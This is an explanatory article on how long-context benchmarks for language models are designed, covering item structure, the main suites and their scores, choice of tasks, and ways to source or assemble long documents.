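# Designing long-context benchmarks for language models: tasks, document lengths and instructions

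## What a long-context benchmark measures

A long-context benchmark tests whether a language model can use a long input, such as a novel, a contract, a set of meeting transcripts or a code repository. The model receives the text with a question or an instruction and writes an answer, which a scoring rule compares with a reference. What counts as long has changed quickly. GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens when *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) tested it. Three years later, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to one million tokens.

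A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word. Tokenizers split text into tokens, and different tokenizers give different counts for the same page. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. An item is one test case, and its input length is the total number of tokens in its long text and instruction. A suite is a benchmark that groups several tasks, usually under a combined score.

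### The parts of an item

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, write every item as an input I, a context C and an answer A. The model gets I and C and has to produce A. Usually I and A are short and C is long. An example from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts, appears in the work of Shaham, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *SCROLLS*:

- **Input:** "Whose initials are on the bottom of the burnt letter to Sir Charles?"
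- **Context:** the text of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, about 59,000 words.
- **Answer:** "Laura Lyons".

In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the first relevant passage comes after nearly 36,000 words, when a servant describes a charred letter signed "L. L." Some 860 words later, another character remembers that Laura Lyons has those initials. About 2,000 words after that, she denies having written to Sir Charles, and a page later she admits it. The book continues for another 20,000 words. A model therefore has to find several passages, connect them and discount a false denial, but all the evidence lies within roughly 3,000 words.

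The same three slots hold different material in other tasks. When the task is to summarise a government report, I is empty, C is the report and A is the summary. In one classification task, C is a set of 100 to 600 labelled example questions, I is a new question and A is its label. In code completion across a repository, C is a set of snippets from other files, I is the preceding lines of the current file and A is the next line.

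Prompts also contain wording that I, C and A leave out. Shaham and colleagues build each prompt from an instruction, the context, a query and a header that marks where the response should start. Bai and colleagues put the instruction both before and after the context, and for NarrativeQA they tell the model to answer in a single phrase if possible, with no explanation. Such an item tests how well a model follows instructions as well as how well it reads, which Bai and colleagues list among the limitations of their suite. Shaham and colleagues found that GPT-4 often gave a correct answer in the wrong format, such as a full sentence instead of the required phrase.

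Answers also differ in how easy they are to check. A closed-ended task has one checkable answer, such as an option letter or a number, while an open-ended task, such as a summary, has many good answers. In *L-Eval*, An, Gong and colleagues (2023) classify seven of their sub-tasks as closed-ended and thirteen as open-ended. They count NarrativeQA as open-ended, although its reference answers average under five words, because a short answer can still have several acceptable wordings.

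### Three quantities in one score

Huang and colleagues distinguish how much context a model accepts, which operations it can perform on that context, and how its performance on those operations degrades as the input grows. Evaluations often combine these into a single score, so a change in the score could come from any of them.

A model's advertised context window predicts little by itself. MiniMax-Text-01 claims a window of four million tokens, but it scored only 45.00 out of 100 in *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), on items of no more than about 256,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues write that it fell behind most models with 128,000-token windows, but in their results only nine of the 25 such models scored higher. Those nine did so even though the test cut the middle out of any item too long for them. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a gap between claimed and effective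 context length. That may be right, but a model that is weak at every length would get the same low average, and only scores broken down by length can distinguish the two cases.

What a model can do with the text depends heavily on the task. At 128K tokens, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one fact in long unrelated text and asks for it back. Both scored 100. On questions over retrieved passages the scores were 59.5 and 70.2, on ranking passages by relevance 14.0 and 50.0, and on writing answers with citations 2.9 and 44.3. A designer who had run only the needle test would have called the models equal. (The metrics differ between tasks, so the safe comparison is between the two models on one task.)

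Measuring the third quantity requires scores at several lengths. Bai and colleagues built a second version of their suite, LongBench-E, with similar numbers of items in three length bands for most tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k had the better overall score, but its average fell from 51.5 on items under 4,000 words to 42.4 on items over 8,000. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a smaller open model, fell only from 44.2 to 43.1, which put it slightly ahead on the longest texts.

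Something similar happens at far greater lengths. Huang and colleagues rank GPT-5.2 fourth when they combine results from 8K to 128K tokens, but eighth when they extend the range to 1M. With the longer range, its retrieval score drops from 88.21 to 47.31, while its score for learning a classification from examples in the prompt is still 97.96. Gemini-2.5-Pro barely declines in tests by Chen and colleagues, scoring 74.50 at 8k tokens and 71.77 at 256k. They conclude that length alone is no longer a challenge for the best models up to 256k, but they base this on one model, and most of the others they plot do decline.

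### Perplexity and the Long Range Arena

Before these suites, many researchers judged long-context models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next token. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

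Shaham, Segal and colleagues object that predicting the next token is mostly a local task, since the last few sentences are usually enough. They also cite work in which masking or down-weighting distant tokens improved perplexity, so a model can score better by ignoring most of its input.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it changes little when a model uses distant context to predict a few of them. Suppose ten tokens in a text of 10,000 depend on something far back, as the letter-writer's name does in the Baskerville example. One model ignores the distant passage and gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.01. Another uses it and gives each 0.9. If their predictions are equal everywhere else and the first model has a perplexity of 10.00, the second has 9.96. Yet the first would probably fail a direct question about the letter-writer, and the second would probably answer it correctly.

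Perplexity is still used despite this criticism because it requires no written questions and works on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Yen and colleagues found in 2024 that developers still relied on perplexity or needle tests, which they attributed partly to most suites requiring an instruction-trained model. They added two worked examples to the prompt for most of their own tasks so that they could also test base models.

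Yi Tay and colleagues released the Long Range Arena in 2021 as an attempt at a common standard for comparing variants of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Only two of its five classification tasks use natural language: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two documents are related. The other three are classifying images and finding paths, both presented as strings of pixels, and evaluating nested lists of mathematical operations.

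Even the two language tasks use short passages. The Arena feeds text in as bytes, roughly one per letter, and cuts each example at 4,000 bytes, which is under 1,000 words. Processing 4,000 steps can strain an architecture, but the text is only as long as a short article. By comparison, the shortest of the seven datasets in *SCROLLS*, a set of non-disclosure agreements, averages 1,706 words per document. Shaham, Segal and colleagues also criticise a third practice, testing models on summaries of academic papers, because it bases too much of the evidence on one kind of prose.

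Their remedy was to use naturally long texts, but this did not guarantee that scores would depend on length. In their baseline runs, BART, an older transformer, read only the first 1,024 tokens of each input (a couple of pages) and averaged 29.01. The Longformer Encoder-Decoder, a variant built for long inputs, read up to 16,384 tokens and averaged 29.16. The extra text did help the Longformer, which averaged only 27.06 when limited to 1,024 tokens, and the team suspected that it was under-trained. Still, the two models' combined scores were nearly the same, even though the Longformer read up to sixteen times as much text.

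### The main suites

Later suites took different approaches. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a small set of hard multiple-choice questions on texts of up to two million words.

| Suite | Year | Tasks | Lengths | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCROLLS* | 2022 | 7 datasets | task averages of 1,706 to 51,653 words | 119,495, of which 17,515 for testing |
| *ZeroSCROLLS* | 2023 | 10 | task averages of 1,749 to 49,384 words | 4,378 |
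| *L-Eval* | 2023 | 20 sub-tasks | about 3k to 200k tokens | over 2,000, on 508 documents |
| *LongBench* | 2023 | 21 datasets | task averages of 1,235 to 18,409 words (English and code) | 4,750 |
| *HELMET* | 2024 | 21 datasets in 7 categories | 8K to 128K tokens | 100 to 600 sampled per dataset |
| *LongBench v2* | 2024 | 6 categories | 8k to 2M words | 503 |
| *LongBench Pro* | 2026 | 25, in 11 groups | 8k to 256k tokens | 1,500 |
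| *ATLAS* | 2026 | 9 components in 8 dimensions | 8K to 1M tokens on its length grid | 6,438 |

Most of the items counted for SCROLLS are training data, because in 2022 researchers still trained a separate model for each task. A year later, Shaham and colleagues dropped the training sets and capped each task at 500 test items to keep runs affordable. The item counts don't show how many documents the items come from, which affects sampling error.

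Lengths are even harder to compare, because suites may count words or tokens and may report averages or limits. Even texts from the same dataset can differ in length between suites. NarrativeQA texts average 51,653 words in *SCROLLS* and 18,409 in *LongBench*.

The suites also overlap. NarrativeQA appears in five of the eight, and *ATLAS* includes all 503 questions of LongBench v2 along with an extended version of a HELMET task. Two suites may therefore give similar results for a model partly because they contain the same material.

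The suites of 2022 and 2023 still matter for their design, but their published model scores are out of date. GPT-4 led the ZeroSCROLLS table with 41.7, using a window that could hold only a fraction of the average NarrativeQA text. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k led the original LongBench results with 44.7. Several of the suites' methods are still in use. Bai and colleagues cut over-long inputs from the middle, because the two ends may hold the instruction or the question, and both 2026 suites do the same. Yen and colleagues took from *L-Eval* the practice of telling the model how long a summary should be.

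### The designer's decisions

Anyone building a new suite has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Which kinds of task should it contain, and should a program generate any of them?
2. Where will the long documents come from, and is it acceptable to assemble them from shorter ones?
3. At which input lengths will each task run, and which tokenizer will do the counting?
4. What form should an answer take, and what rule or judge will score it?
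5. How should the instruction tell the model what to do?
6. Who will write the questions, and who will check them?
7. Could a model answer correctly without the document, or with only a small part of it?
8. How many documents can the budget cover, and how many questions on each?
9. How should scores on different tasks be compared, and should they be combined into one number at all?

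## Choosing the kinds of task

Long-context suites use a fairly small set of tasks, but a task's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. Two question-answering items can differ greatly in how much of the text the model has to use, which Chen and colleagues call the context requirement. The requirement is partial when the evidence is in one passage, and full when the model has to combine evidence from across the document. Most kinds of task come in both versions.

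### Finding and connecting information

The most familiar kind of task is question answering over a single document. *SCROLLS* includes questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on stories and articles. One asks why an alien expert's expression is so horrible. Three of the four options treat the expression as a clue to the plot, but the correct one says that his species has fifty-eight pointed teeth. The story mentions the teeth when a different alien smiles, some 1,400 words before the expert frowns. A model has to connect that detail with the later scene and reject the more dramatic explanations. QuALITY labels a question hard if most of a separate group of readers, who had only a short time to skim the text, got it wrong. Half of the questions are hard by this measure.

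In multi-document question answering, the facts needed for an answer are in separate texts. A question might ask where the director of a film was born, when one text names the director and another gives the birthplace. Shaham and colleagues use MuSiQue, which supplies 20 Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. They made 100 of their 500 questions unanswerable from the paragraphs, so a model has to notice when a fact is missing. A program that always replied "Unanswerable" scored 20.0, and ChatGPT scored only 27.1.

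Retrieval is narrower because the model only has to find something and identify or copy it. Bai and colleagues give the model 30 Wikipedia passages and GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary of one of them, then ask which passage the summary matches. OpenAI's MRCR test hides the target among very similar material. For example, a long conversation contains several poems on the same topic, and the model has to reproduce the second one.

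Re-ranking requires a model to compare passages as well as find them. Yen and colleagues give the model a search query and a shuffled set of web passages, each with a relevance label that the model can't see. The model has to list the ten most relevant passages in order, so it can't stop at the first good one, because a better one may come later. To test answering with citations, they give the model retrieved passages and a question that needs a long answer. The model has to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages that support it, and it can cite the wrong passages even when its facts are right.

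### Summarising and aggregating

In one summarisation item in *SCROLLS*, the model must recap an episode of *The Big Bang Theory*. One sentence of the reference recap says that Leonard and his friends hide from the sick Sheldon at a film marathon and leave Penny to look after him. The evidence for that sentence is scattered over about 1,500 words of the script. Other summaries answer a query, such as "What did the group discuss about production costs of the product?" for a transcript of a product meeting. The model can then ignore much of the meeting, but the query writers had to choose topics that took up at least 200 words or ten turns of conversation.

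An aggregation task also depends on many parts of the text, but its answer can be as short as a number. Shaham and colleagues built two such tasks. In SpaceDigest, the model reads 50 reviews of a hotel, without their star ratings, and gives the percentage that are positive. The team left out three-star reviews so that every review was clearly positive or negative. In BookSumSort, the model puts shuffled chapter summaries of a novel, play or long poem back in order. The median list has 15 summaries. The team removed phrases that revealed the order, such as "Chapter 8 begins".

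People find the hotel task easy. Five annotators, working on sets of ten reviews, misjudged only 8 of 500 reviews and made no mistakes in adding up the results. GPT-4 scored 62.8, compared with an estimated 93.3 for people and 45.0 for always answering 50%. On BookSumSort, leaving the summaries in the order given scores 50, and only GPT-4 beat that, with 60.5. Truncation probably caused some of the low scores, since the inputs average 6,840 words, or roughly 9,000 tokens, and none of the general-purpose models in the comparison read more than 8,192 tokens.

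### Examples, code and conversation

In many-shot learning, the long text is a collection of worked examples. Yen and colleagues use classification datasets with up to 151 categories and replace category names such as "location" with numbers. The model then has to use the examples to learn what each category means, whereas with the names it could ignore them and classify a new question from its training.

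An and colleagues use a smaller version, in which 16 solved school maths problems precede a new one. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k got 84% right with 16 examples and 79% with eight. The sub-task has only 100 problems, so that difference would be five problems.

Code and dialogue are types of material, and a designer can ask for almost any operation on them. An and colleagues ask for the output of a long Python program that calls NumPy functions, which they renamed so that the model can't rely on memory. Huang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about whole repositories and a separate set of tasks in which the model has to write a working patch.

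Dialogue memory often depends on knowing who said what, and when. In one item from *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, a book club plans a dinner in a long group chat, and the date and venue change as members raise conflicting constraints. The model has to work out the final plan and name the person who settled it. Models often confused the participants in such chats. Human annotators put these items together, whereas Huang and colleagues used language models to generate conversations long enough for their memory task. They warn that this may favour models similar to the generators.

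### How the suites chose their tasks

*SCROLLS* combines seven existing datasets, chosen by hand for naturally long texts from several domains and for tasks that draw on distant parts of a text. Three are for summarisation and three for question answering. In the seventh, ContractNLI, the model must decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a given statement. Reusing datasets takes little effort, but it limits a suite to what other researchers have already built.

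A year later, Shaham and colleagues kept six of these datasets and dropped the contracts. They added MuSiQue and a set of story summaries written to answer questions. They found no existing dataset for the aggregation tasks they wanted, so they made SpaceDigest from existing hotel reviews and BookSumSort from existing book summaries.

An and colleagues were more concerned with fair scoring. They wanted more closed-ended tasks than the rival suites had, because automatic scoring of open-ended answers can be biased. Closed-ended tasks still make up only about a third of their sub-tasks, but they account for nearly half of the questions (1,047 of 2,197). They also wrote questions to fill gaps they had noticed, such as a set on companies' earnings calls. Another new sub-task asks true-or-false questions about science fiction. Most of the correct answers contradict real physics, so a model that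 relies on its training instead of the story will get those wrong.

Bai and colleagues wanted variety, so they chose six categories (single-document questions, multi-document questions, summarisation, few-shot learning, synthetic tasks and code completion) and included tasks in both English and Chinese. The categories overlap because "few-shot learning" describes the prompt, "synthetic" describes how the team made the items, and "code" describes the material. The few-shot category contains classification, dialogue summaries and trivia questions, so its average score is hard to interpret.

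Yen and colleagues started from applications because they thought earlier suites covered too few. Their seven categories are answering from retrieved passages, answering with citations, re-ranking, many-shot learning, long-document questions, summarisation and synthetic recall. Synthetic recall isn't really an application, and they kept only synthetic tasks whose scores correlated well with scores on the applied tasks. They also required every dataset to reach 128K tokens, which ruled out several popular older ones, including QuALITY, whose longest text is about 11K tokens.

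Chen and colleagues give each of 11 types of task a version with a full context requirement and one with a partial requirement. Three types have a third version, which makes 25 tasks in total, 14 full and 11 partial. In the full version of the citation task, the model must give the source of every sentence, while in the partial version it must do so only for specified sentences. Such pairs can show whether a model has trouble with a type of task or with using the whole document. Some pairs are not clean comparisons, however. In one clustering pair, the model must give the proportion of every category in the full version but the members of one category in the partial version, and the two versions use different scoring rules.

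Huang and colleagues separate three basic operations (retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning) from five applications (question answering, learning from examples, code, memory and a mixed set of realistic questions). They do this to trace failures to their causes. The two groups of tasks rank models differently. At lengths up to 128K tokens, Kimi-K2.6 came 18th of 26 on the basic operations and sixth on the applications. GPT-5.2 came third on the basic operations and 12th on the applications, leaving out the mixed set.

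They also required each component to extend to different lengths, have a deterministic score and distinguish between models. Because of these conditions, the team left out summarisation, which they didn't trust any automatic method to score, and designed the question-answering component to ask the model for relevant passages. That component therefore doesn't test whether the model can answer the question.

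Starting from applications, as Yen and colleagues did, is the most direct way to support a claim about usefulness. Testing basic operations separately is more helpful for finding out why a model fails. Scoring and length limits affect the choice of tasks under either approach, and designers should say which tasks they excluded.

### How small changes alter difficulty

Researchers had been testing long-context models by giving them a conversation that moved through a series of topics and asking for the first one. An and colleagues found this too easy to separate the models of 2023. When they asked for the second or third topic instead, using the same type of conversation with an average length of about 12,500 tokens, nearly all the open-source models struggled. This is probably because the first topic is always at the start, so a model can find it by position. To find the second, it has to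 detect where the first one ends.

Bai and colleagues made two very different tasks from Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 71.0 at matching a summary to one of 30 passages, but only 4.5 at counting the distinct passages in a shuffled set with repeats. It scored lower at counting because that task requires comparing the passages with one another and because a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

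It is worth trying several versions of a task on a few models before writing hundreds of items. An easy version can still serve as a control. For example, if a model names the first topic of a conversation but not the second, it can at least read the conversation and understand the instruction.

### Aggregation in Oolong

SpaceDigest has one question type and fixed-size sets of reviews. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many types of question and to inputs of up to four million tokens. It fills the input with short texts from ten classification datasets, such as news items that belong under sport, business, world news or science. Each text has a date and a user number, but no label. Some questions ask about overall counts, such as which category is most common. Others restrict the count to certain users, or ask how the distribution changed after a certain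 date.

The individual judgements are meant to be easy. Bertsch and colleagues removed any text that two fairly weak models both misclassified, and these texts made up at most 0.635% of any dataset. Yet scores drop quickly with length. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, fell from 90.94 at 8K tokens to 62.42 at 128K, where no other model reached 50. GPT-5 fell from 85.56 to 46.36 over the same range.

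To find out why, they put the correct label next to every text. This raised the four models' scores by 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs. Misclassification therefore explains only a small part of the decline. Most of the difficulty is in picking out the relevant texts and counting accurately.

Oolong's second half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. A typical question is "Total number of rolls in this episode?" Fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, so reliable answers were available without new annotation. One episode is about 55K tokens, and the longest inputs combine 24 episodes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.71 on single episodes and 54.07 on inputs of around 175K tokens.

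A model need not do the synthetic half in one go, because a program could send it one text at a time and add up the labels. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would work in theory, but argue that ordinary users upload a whole file and ask a question, and seldom divide up the job. The transcripts are harder to divide, since players may discuss one spell over many turns or revise an event later. When the team gave GPT-5 a search tool and up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. That was a simple system, so a better one might close the gap.

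Models can also score low for reasons other than bad counting. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.11 on the synthetic half, and in 56.3% of the outputs the team examined, it never gave an answer, often because it ran out of room while reasoning. At 256K tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was right more often when it answered (52.8% against 44.5%), but its overall score was much lower. Designers of aggregation tasks should report missing answers and refusals separately.

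Huang and colleagues adopted Oolong's synthetic half for their own suite after finding that the best models already scored close to the maximum on the aggregation tasks in RULER, an older set of synthetic tests.

### Learning from context in CL-bench

In most of the tasks above, the text supplies facts and the model already knows how to use them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether a model can learn new knowledge from the text and apply it. Experts invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered existing material or chose very obscure sources. The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and each context with its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. Without the context, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

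The tasks fall into four categories: reasoning with specialist knowledge, applying a system of rules, following a procedure, and discovering patterns in data or working in a simulated environment. One procedural task gives the model the manual for a drone delivery system. The user wants hazardous goods delivered urgently and asks for a nonexistent function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't specify the drone or the destination. It failed the task because it met only two of the four criteria.

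Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The fourth category was the hardest, with an average of about 11%. A different scoring rule might give higher numbers, because an answer has to meet all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, which average 16.6 per task. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each of 17 independent criteria, it would solve 17% of the tasks. Real failures aren't independent, but a 17% solve rate is compatible with answers that are mostly right.

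Context length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The inputs average only 10.4K tokens, which is shorter than in most suites. Dou and colleagues do report lower solve rates for longer inputs. But their longest band starts at 120K tokens, while their statistics give a maximum input of 65K, so it is unclear what that band contains. In *CL-bench Life*, which uses chats, notes and activity logs, solve rates weren't strongly related to length. The best of its ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks.

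*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements in CL-bench to the task or its context, and 71.6% to an explicit declaration. It also found that twelve existing methods brought only limited gains over giving the model the whole context. CL-bench may therefore measure careful compliance with many stated requirements as much as learning.

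Within law, models' scores depended greatly on the type of task. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying regulations. They did substantially worse at giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and judging how principles applied to a dispute. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on legal advice.

### From a claim to a task list

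Suppose a designer wants a suite that predicts how useful a model will be for reviewing contracts. That goal is too vague to guide the choice of tasks. A better claim would specify the user, the documents and the result that matters: "Models with higher scores make fewer errors when they help a company's lawyers review commercial contracts of up to 70,000 tokens."

The designer should then ask lawyers what they do during a review, and find a task for each part of the job. The list might look like this:

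| Part of the review | Kind of task | Context requirement | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clause on liability | Retrieval | Partial | CUAD, a contract dataset used by An and colleagues |
| Decide whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or is silent | Question answering | Partial, but full if it is silent | ContractNLI |
| Find clauses that break company policy | Rule checking | Partial | Rule-violation task of Chen and colleagues |
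| Find clauses that contradict each other | Consistency checking | Full | Conflict task of Chen and colleagues |
| Identify what a new draft changes | Version comparison | Both | Version tasks of Chen and colleagues |
| Count the payments due before a certain date | Aggregation | Full | New items, modelled on Oolong |
| Advise on a dispute under unfamiliar rules | Learning from context | Full | New items, modelled on CL-bench |
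| Report each problem with its clause number | Answering with citations | Both | Citation tasks of Chen and colleagues |

Existing data would cover only part of this list. The suite by An and colleagues includes 20 contracts from CUAD, which average about 31,000 tokens and reach nearly 69,000, so their length suits the claim. ContractNLI has 607 agreements, but they are much shorter and all use the same 17 statements. Chen and colleagues have 60 items for each of 25 tasks, but half are in Chinese and the documents come from many fields. The designer could copy the form of these tasks but would need to write new items about contracts.

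The next step is to remove tasks that don't support the claim, such as coding and classification from hundreds of examples. Re-ranking can go too, unless the lawyers also search large collections of contracts. A general summary could stay if lawyers use one, but a list of problems with clause numbers is closer to their work and easier to check.

Some tasks need a control. For the policy check, the designer can run a second version that gives the model only the relevant clause and the policy. If the model fails on the full contract but succeeds on the single clause, it has trouble finding the clause. If it fails on both, it can't apply the policy. Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct labels for the same reason.

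A pilot with a few strong and weak models will then show which tasks are too easy or too hard. The designer can adjust these tasks slightly, for example by asking for the second amendment to a clause instead of the first. A task that lawyers depend on is worth keeping even if all models do well on it. It can serve as a minimum requirement, outside the main score.

Finally, the designer has to test whether benchmark scores predict how much models help with the job. Lawyers could review the same contracts with help from different models, and the designer could count the errors that remain. If lawyers using higher-scoring models don't leave fewer errors, the task list is wrong, however closely it resembles the job. A designer who can't run that study should make a narrower claim, such as "this suite measures how well models find, compare and check clauses in commercial contracts".

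## Finding or assembling long documents

The obvious source of long texts for the contract suite is real contracts of up to 70,000 tokens, but there may be too few of them, and their lengths are fixed. A designer who wants to know how length affects scores needs a way to vary it. There are four ways to obtain long input, and many suites use more than one.

| Source | What the designer controls | Main cost | Main distortion |
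|---|---|---|---|
| Natural document | Genre, and length within limits | Finding texts and writing questions about them | Genre, vocabulary and density of evidence change along with length |
| Several related documents, joined | Number and order of documents | Low if someone has already grouped them | The parts don't depend on one another |
| Evidence surrounded by distractors | Length, position of the evidence, similarity of the distractors | Checking that no distractor gives an answer | The evidence may stand out from the padding |
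| Text generated by a program | Almost everything | Writing the program, then very little per item | The text is unlike most of what people read |

### Natural documents

Chen and colleagues used only natural documents, and collected them in four steps:

1. Gather public documents from the internet in English and Chinese. Theirs cover news, medicine, law, literature and other fields, in formats that range from reports to code and tables.
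2. Count the tokens in each document with one tokenizer, in their case that of the Qwen models.
3. Assign a document to one of six target lengths if it is within 20% of the target. A "32k" document can have about 26k to 38k tokens, while a document of 22k tokens fits no target and drops out.
4. Have people review the documents and remove any that are private, under copyright or otherwise unsuitable.

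The fourth step affects which kinds of documents a suite can include. Most recent novels are under copyright and many business contracts are confidential, so a collection of this kind will probably contain few of either.

Natural documents give the most direct evidence about real use, but they are expensive because someone has to understand a long text well enough to write and check questions about it. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that once annotators have written the questions, a designer can't easily extend the task to a new situation. Natural texts also have so many features that it is hard to tell why a model failed on one.

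Document length rarely varies alone. In *LongBench*, the scientific papers average 3,619 words and the stories and film scripts 18,409. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, a model from 2023, scored 43.3 on questions about the papers and 23.6 on questions about the stories, with the same metric. Length may explain some of the difference, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. A paper often repeats its main result in the abstract, the tables and the conclusion, whereas a novel may mention a decisive fact only once. The vocabulary and the question writers are different too. Many of the stories were also too long for the model's context window, so it received only part of their text.

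Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by running every task at every target length, with five items for each combination of task, language and length. But the 8k and 256k items still use different documents. An 8k-token legal document might be a simple lease, while a 256k-token one might be a merger agreement with dozens of schedules.

For LongBench-E, Bai and colleagues sampled evenly by length within each dataset, so researchers can compare long and short texts from the same source. This reduces differences in genre, but a long government report, for example, may still cover more subjects than a short one.

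In a stricter comparison, the model answers the same question about a full document and a shortened version that keeps the evidence. Any difference in score then comes from the text the designer cut. Someone has to check the shortened version, because the cut may have removed a definition or an event that the answer depends on.

Even in natural text, designers have some control over where the evidence falls, because they can choose which passages to ask about. For a set of questions on reports, legal documents and articles, Bai and colleagues had their annotators spread the evidence fairly randomly through the texts. Otherwise a model could have done well by concentrating on the beginning and the end.

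### Joining related documents

The simplest way to make a longer text is to join several documents. For MultiNews, a summarisation dataset, Bai and colleagues took groups of two to ten news articles about the same event, numbered the articles and joined them. This took very little work, because the groups and their summaries already existed. It also resembles some real use, since people give models folders of articles, search results or case files.

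The parts of a single long document, such as a contract, depend on each other more than the articles in a set do. In a contract, a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a clause on page 60, and an amendment at the end can cancel both. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, Laura Lyons's denial matters only because an earlier passage has linked her initials to the burnt letter. If a designer removes one news article from a set or changes the order, the other articles still make sense. Articles about one event also repeat each other, so a model may be able to write much of the summary after reading only two of them.

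A 100,000-token input made by joining short documents may require little more than reading each document separately. The designer can add some dependence between documents by asking questions that need facts from more than one, although only the questions then connect them.

### Surrounding the evidence with distractors

Bai and colleagues did this with three sets of multi-step questions about Wikipedia. Each question came with two to four paragraphs that supported the answer and several that didn't. They built the inputs as follows:

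1. Find the complete Wikipedia passages that contain the supporting paragraphs, and include them all.
2. Add complete passages that contain the distracting paragraphs until the text reaches a maximum length.
3. Shuffle the passages.

The resulting datasets have average lengths between 4,887 and 11,214 words. Shuffling prevents a model from succeeding because the evidence always comes first, but designers can't tell whether position matters unless they record where the evidence ended up.

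Many designers choose distractors at random. For each Chinese question from the DuReader dataset, Bai and colleagues combined a few related documents with arbitrary ones to make 20. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) inserts the paragraph with the answer among random paragraphs from the same question-answering dataset.

In *HELMET*, Yen and colleagues choose distractors that are relevant to the question. They use a search system to rank Wikipedia passages by similarity to the question, discard those that contain the answer, and fill the input to the required length with the highest-ranked passages that remain. For most of these datasets, they then place the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions in turn, which makes six items from each question. These items can reveal an effect of position, but they are not independent.

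Relevant distractors are harder because a model can't rule them out by topic. Suppose a question asks when a certain railway bridge opened. If the distractors are random passages, only the passage with the answer mentions a bridge, so matching that one word is enough. A search system would instead supply passages about the bridge's designer, its later repairs and the road bridge next to it, and several would contain the word "opened" and a year. The model then has to check that a passage is about the right bridge and the right event.

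Hsieh and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a needle test, in which the model must return the number paired with a given keyword. They tested Yi-34B, an open model, on inputs of 256K tokens. Its score fell by about 40 points when they replaced the essays in the haystack with other keyword-number pairs. The model often returned a number located near the right one in the text, so it seems to have found the approximate place but not the exact line.

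Choosing distractors by search has two weaknesses. First, removing passages that contain the answer's exact words can leave passages that express it differently or support another acceptable answer. Second, the average distractor becomes less relevant as the input gets longer. If passages average 130 tokens, an 8K input holds about 60, all from near the top of the ranking, while a 128K input holds nearly 1,000, most of them much less similar to the question. This makes the average distractor easier to reject in the longer input, which could hide part of the effect of length. One solution is to keep the proportion of close matches constant, for example at one passage in ten for every length.

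### Text generated by a program

*RULER* consists of 13 tasks that a program can generate at any length. Hsieh and colleagues produced 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, for a total of 39,000 prompts per model, without asking anyone to write a question. They picked tasks that most models could do reasonably well at 4K, so that any decline at greater lengths would show.

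Several tasks are harder versions of the needle test. The hidden item can be a word, a seven-digit number or a 32-digit identifier, and the model may have to return several items. In variable tracking, the designer scatters a chain of statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" through the text, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The designer can lengthen the chain or add other chains as distractors.

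A detail of the program that generates a task can change the effect of length. In one word-frequency task, the model has to list the ten most common words in a long list. As the list grows, the number of common words stays the same while the number of uncommon words increases. The common words therefore make up a smaller share of a longer list, so the task changes in more than length.

The other task asks for the three most frequent words in a coded text. The expected count of the word with frequency rank $k$ is

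$$f_k = \frac{k^{-\alpha}N}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

where $N$ is the total number of words, $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how quickly the counts fall, and the zeta function $\zeta(\alpha)$ makes the counts add up to $N$. The top-ranked word is noise, so the correct answers are the words ranked second to fourth. The closest decision is between the fourth word and the fifth, whose counts have the ratio $(5/4)^{\alpha}$. The ratio is 1.56 if $\alpha$ is 2, and 1.40 if $\alpha$ is 1.5, so a lower setting makes the task harder. Because $N$ doesn't appear in the ratio, a longer text leaves this comparison as it was. A fall in score is therefore easier to attribute to length here than in the common-words task.

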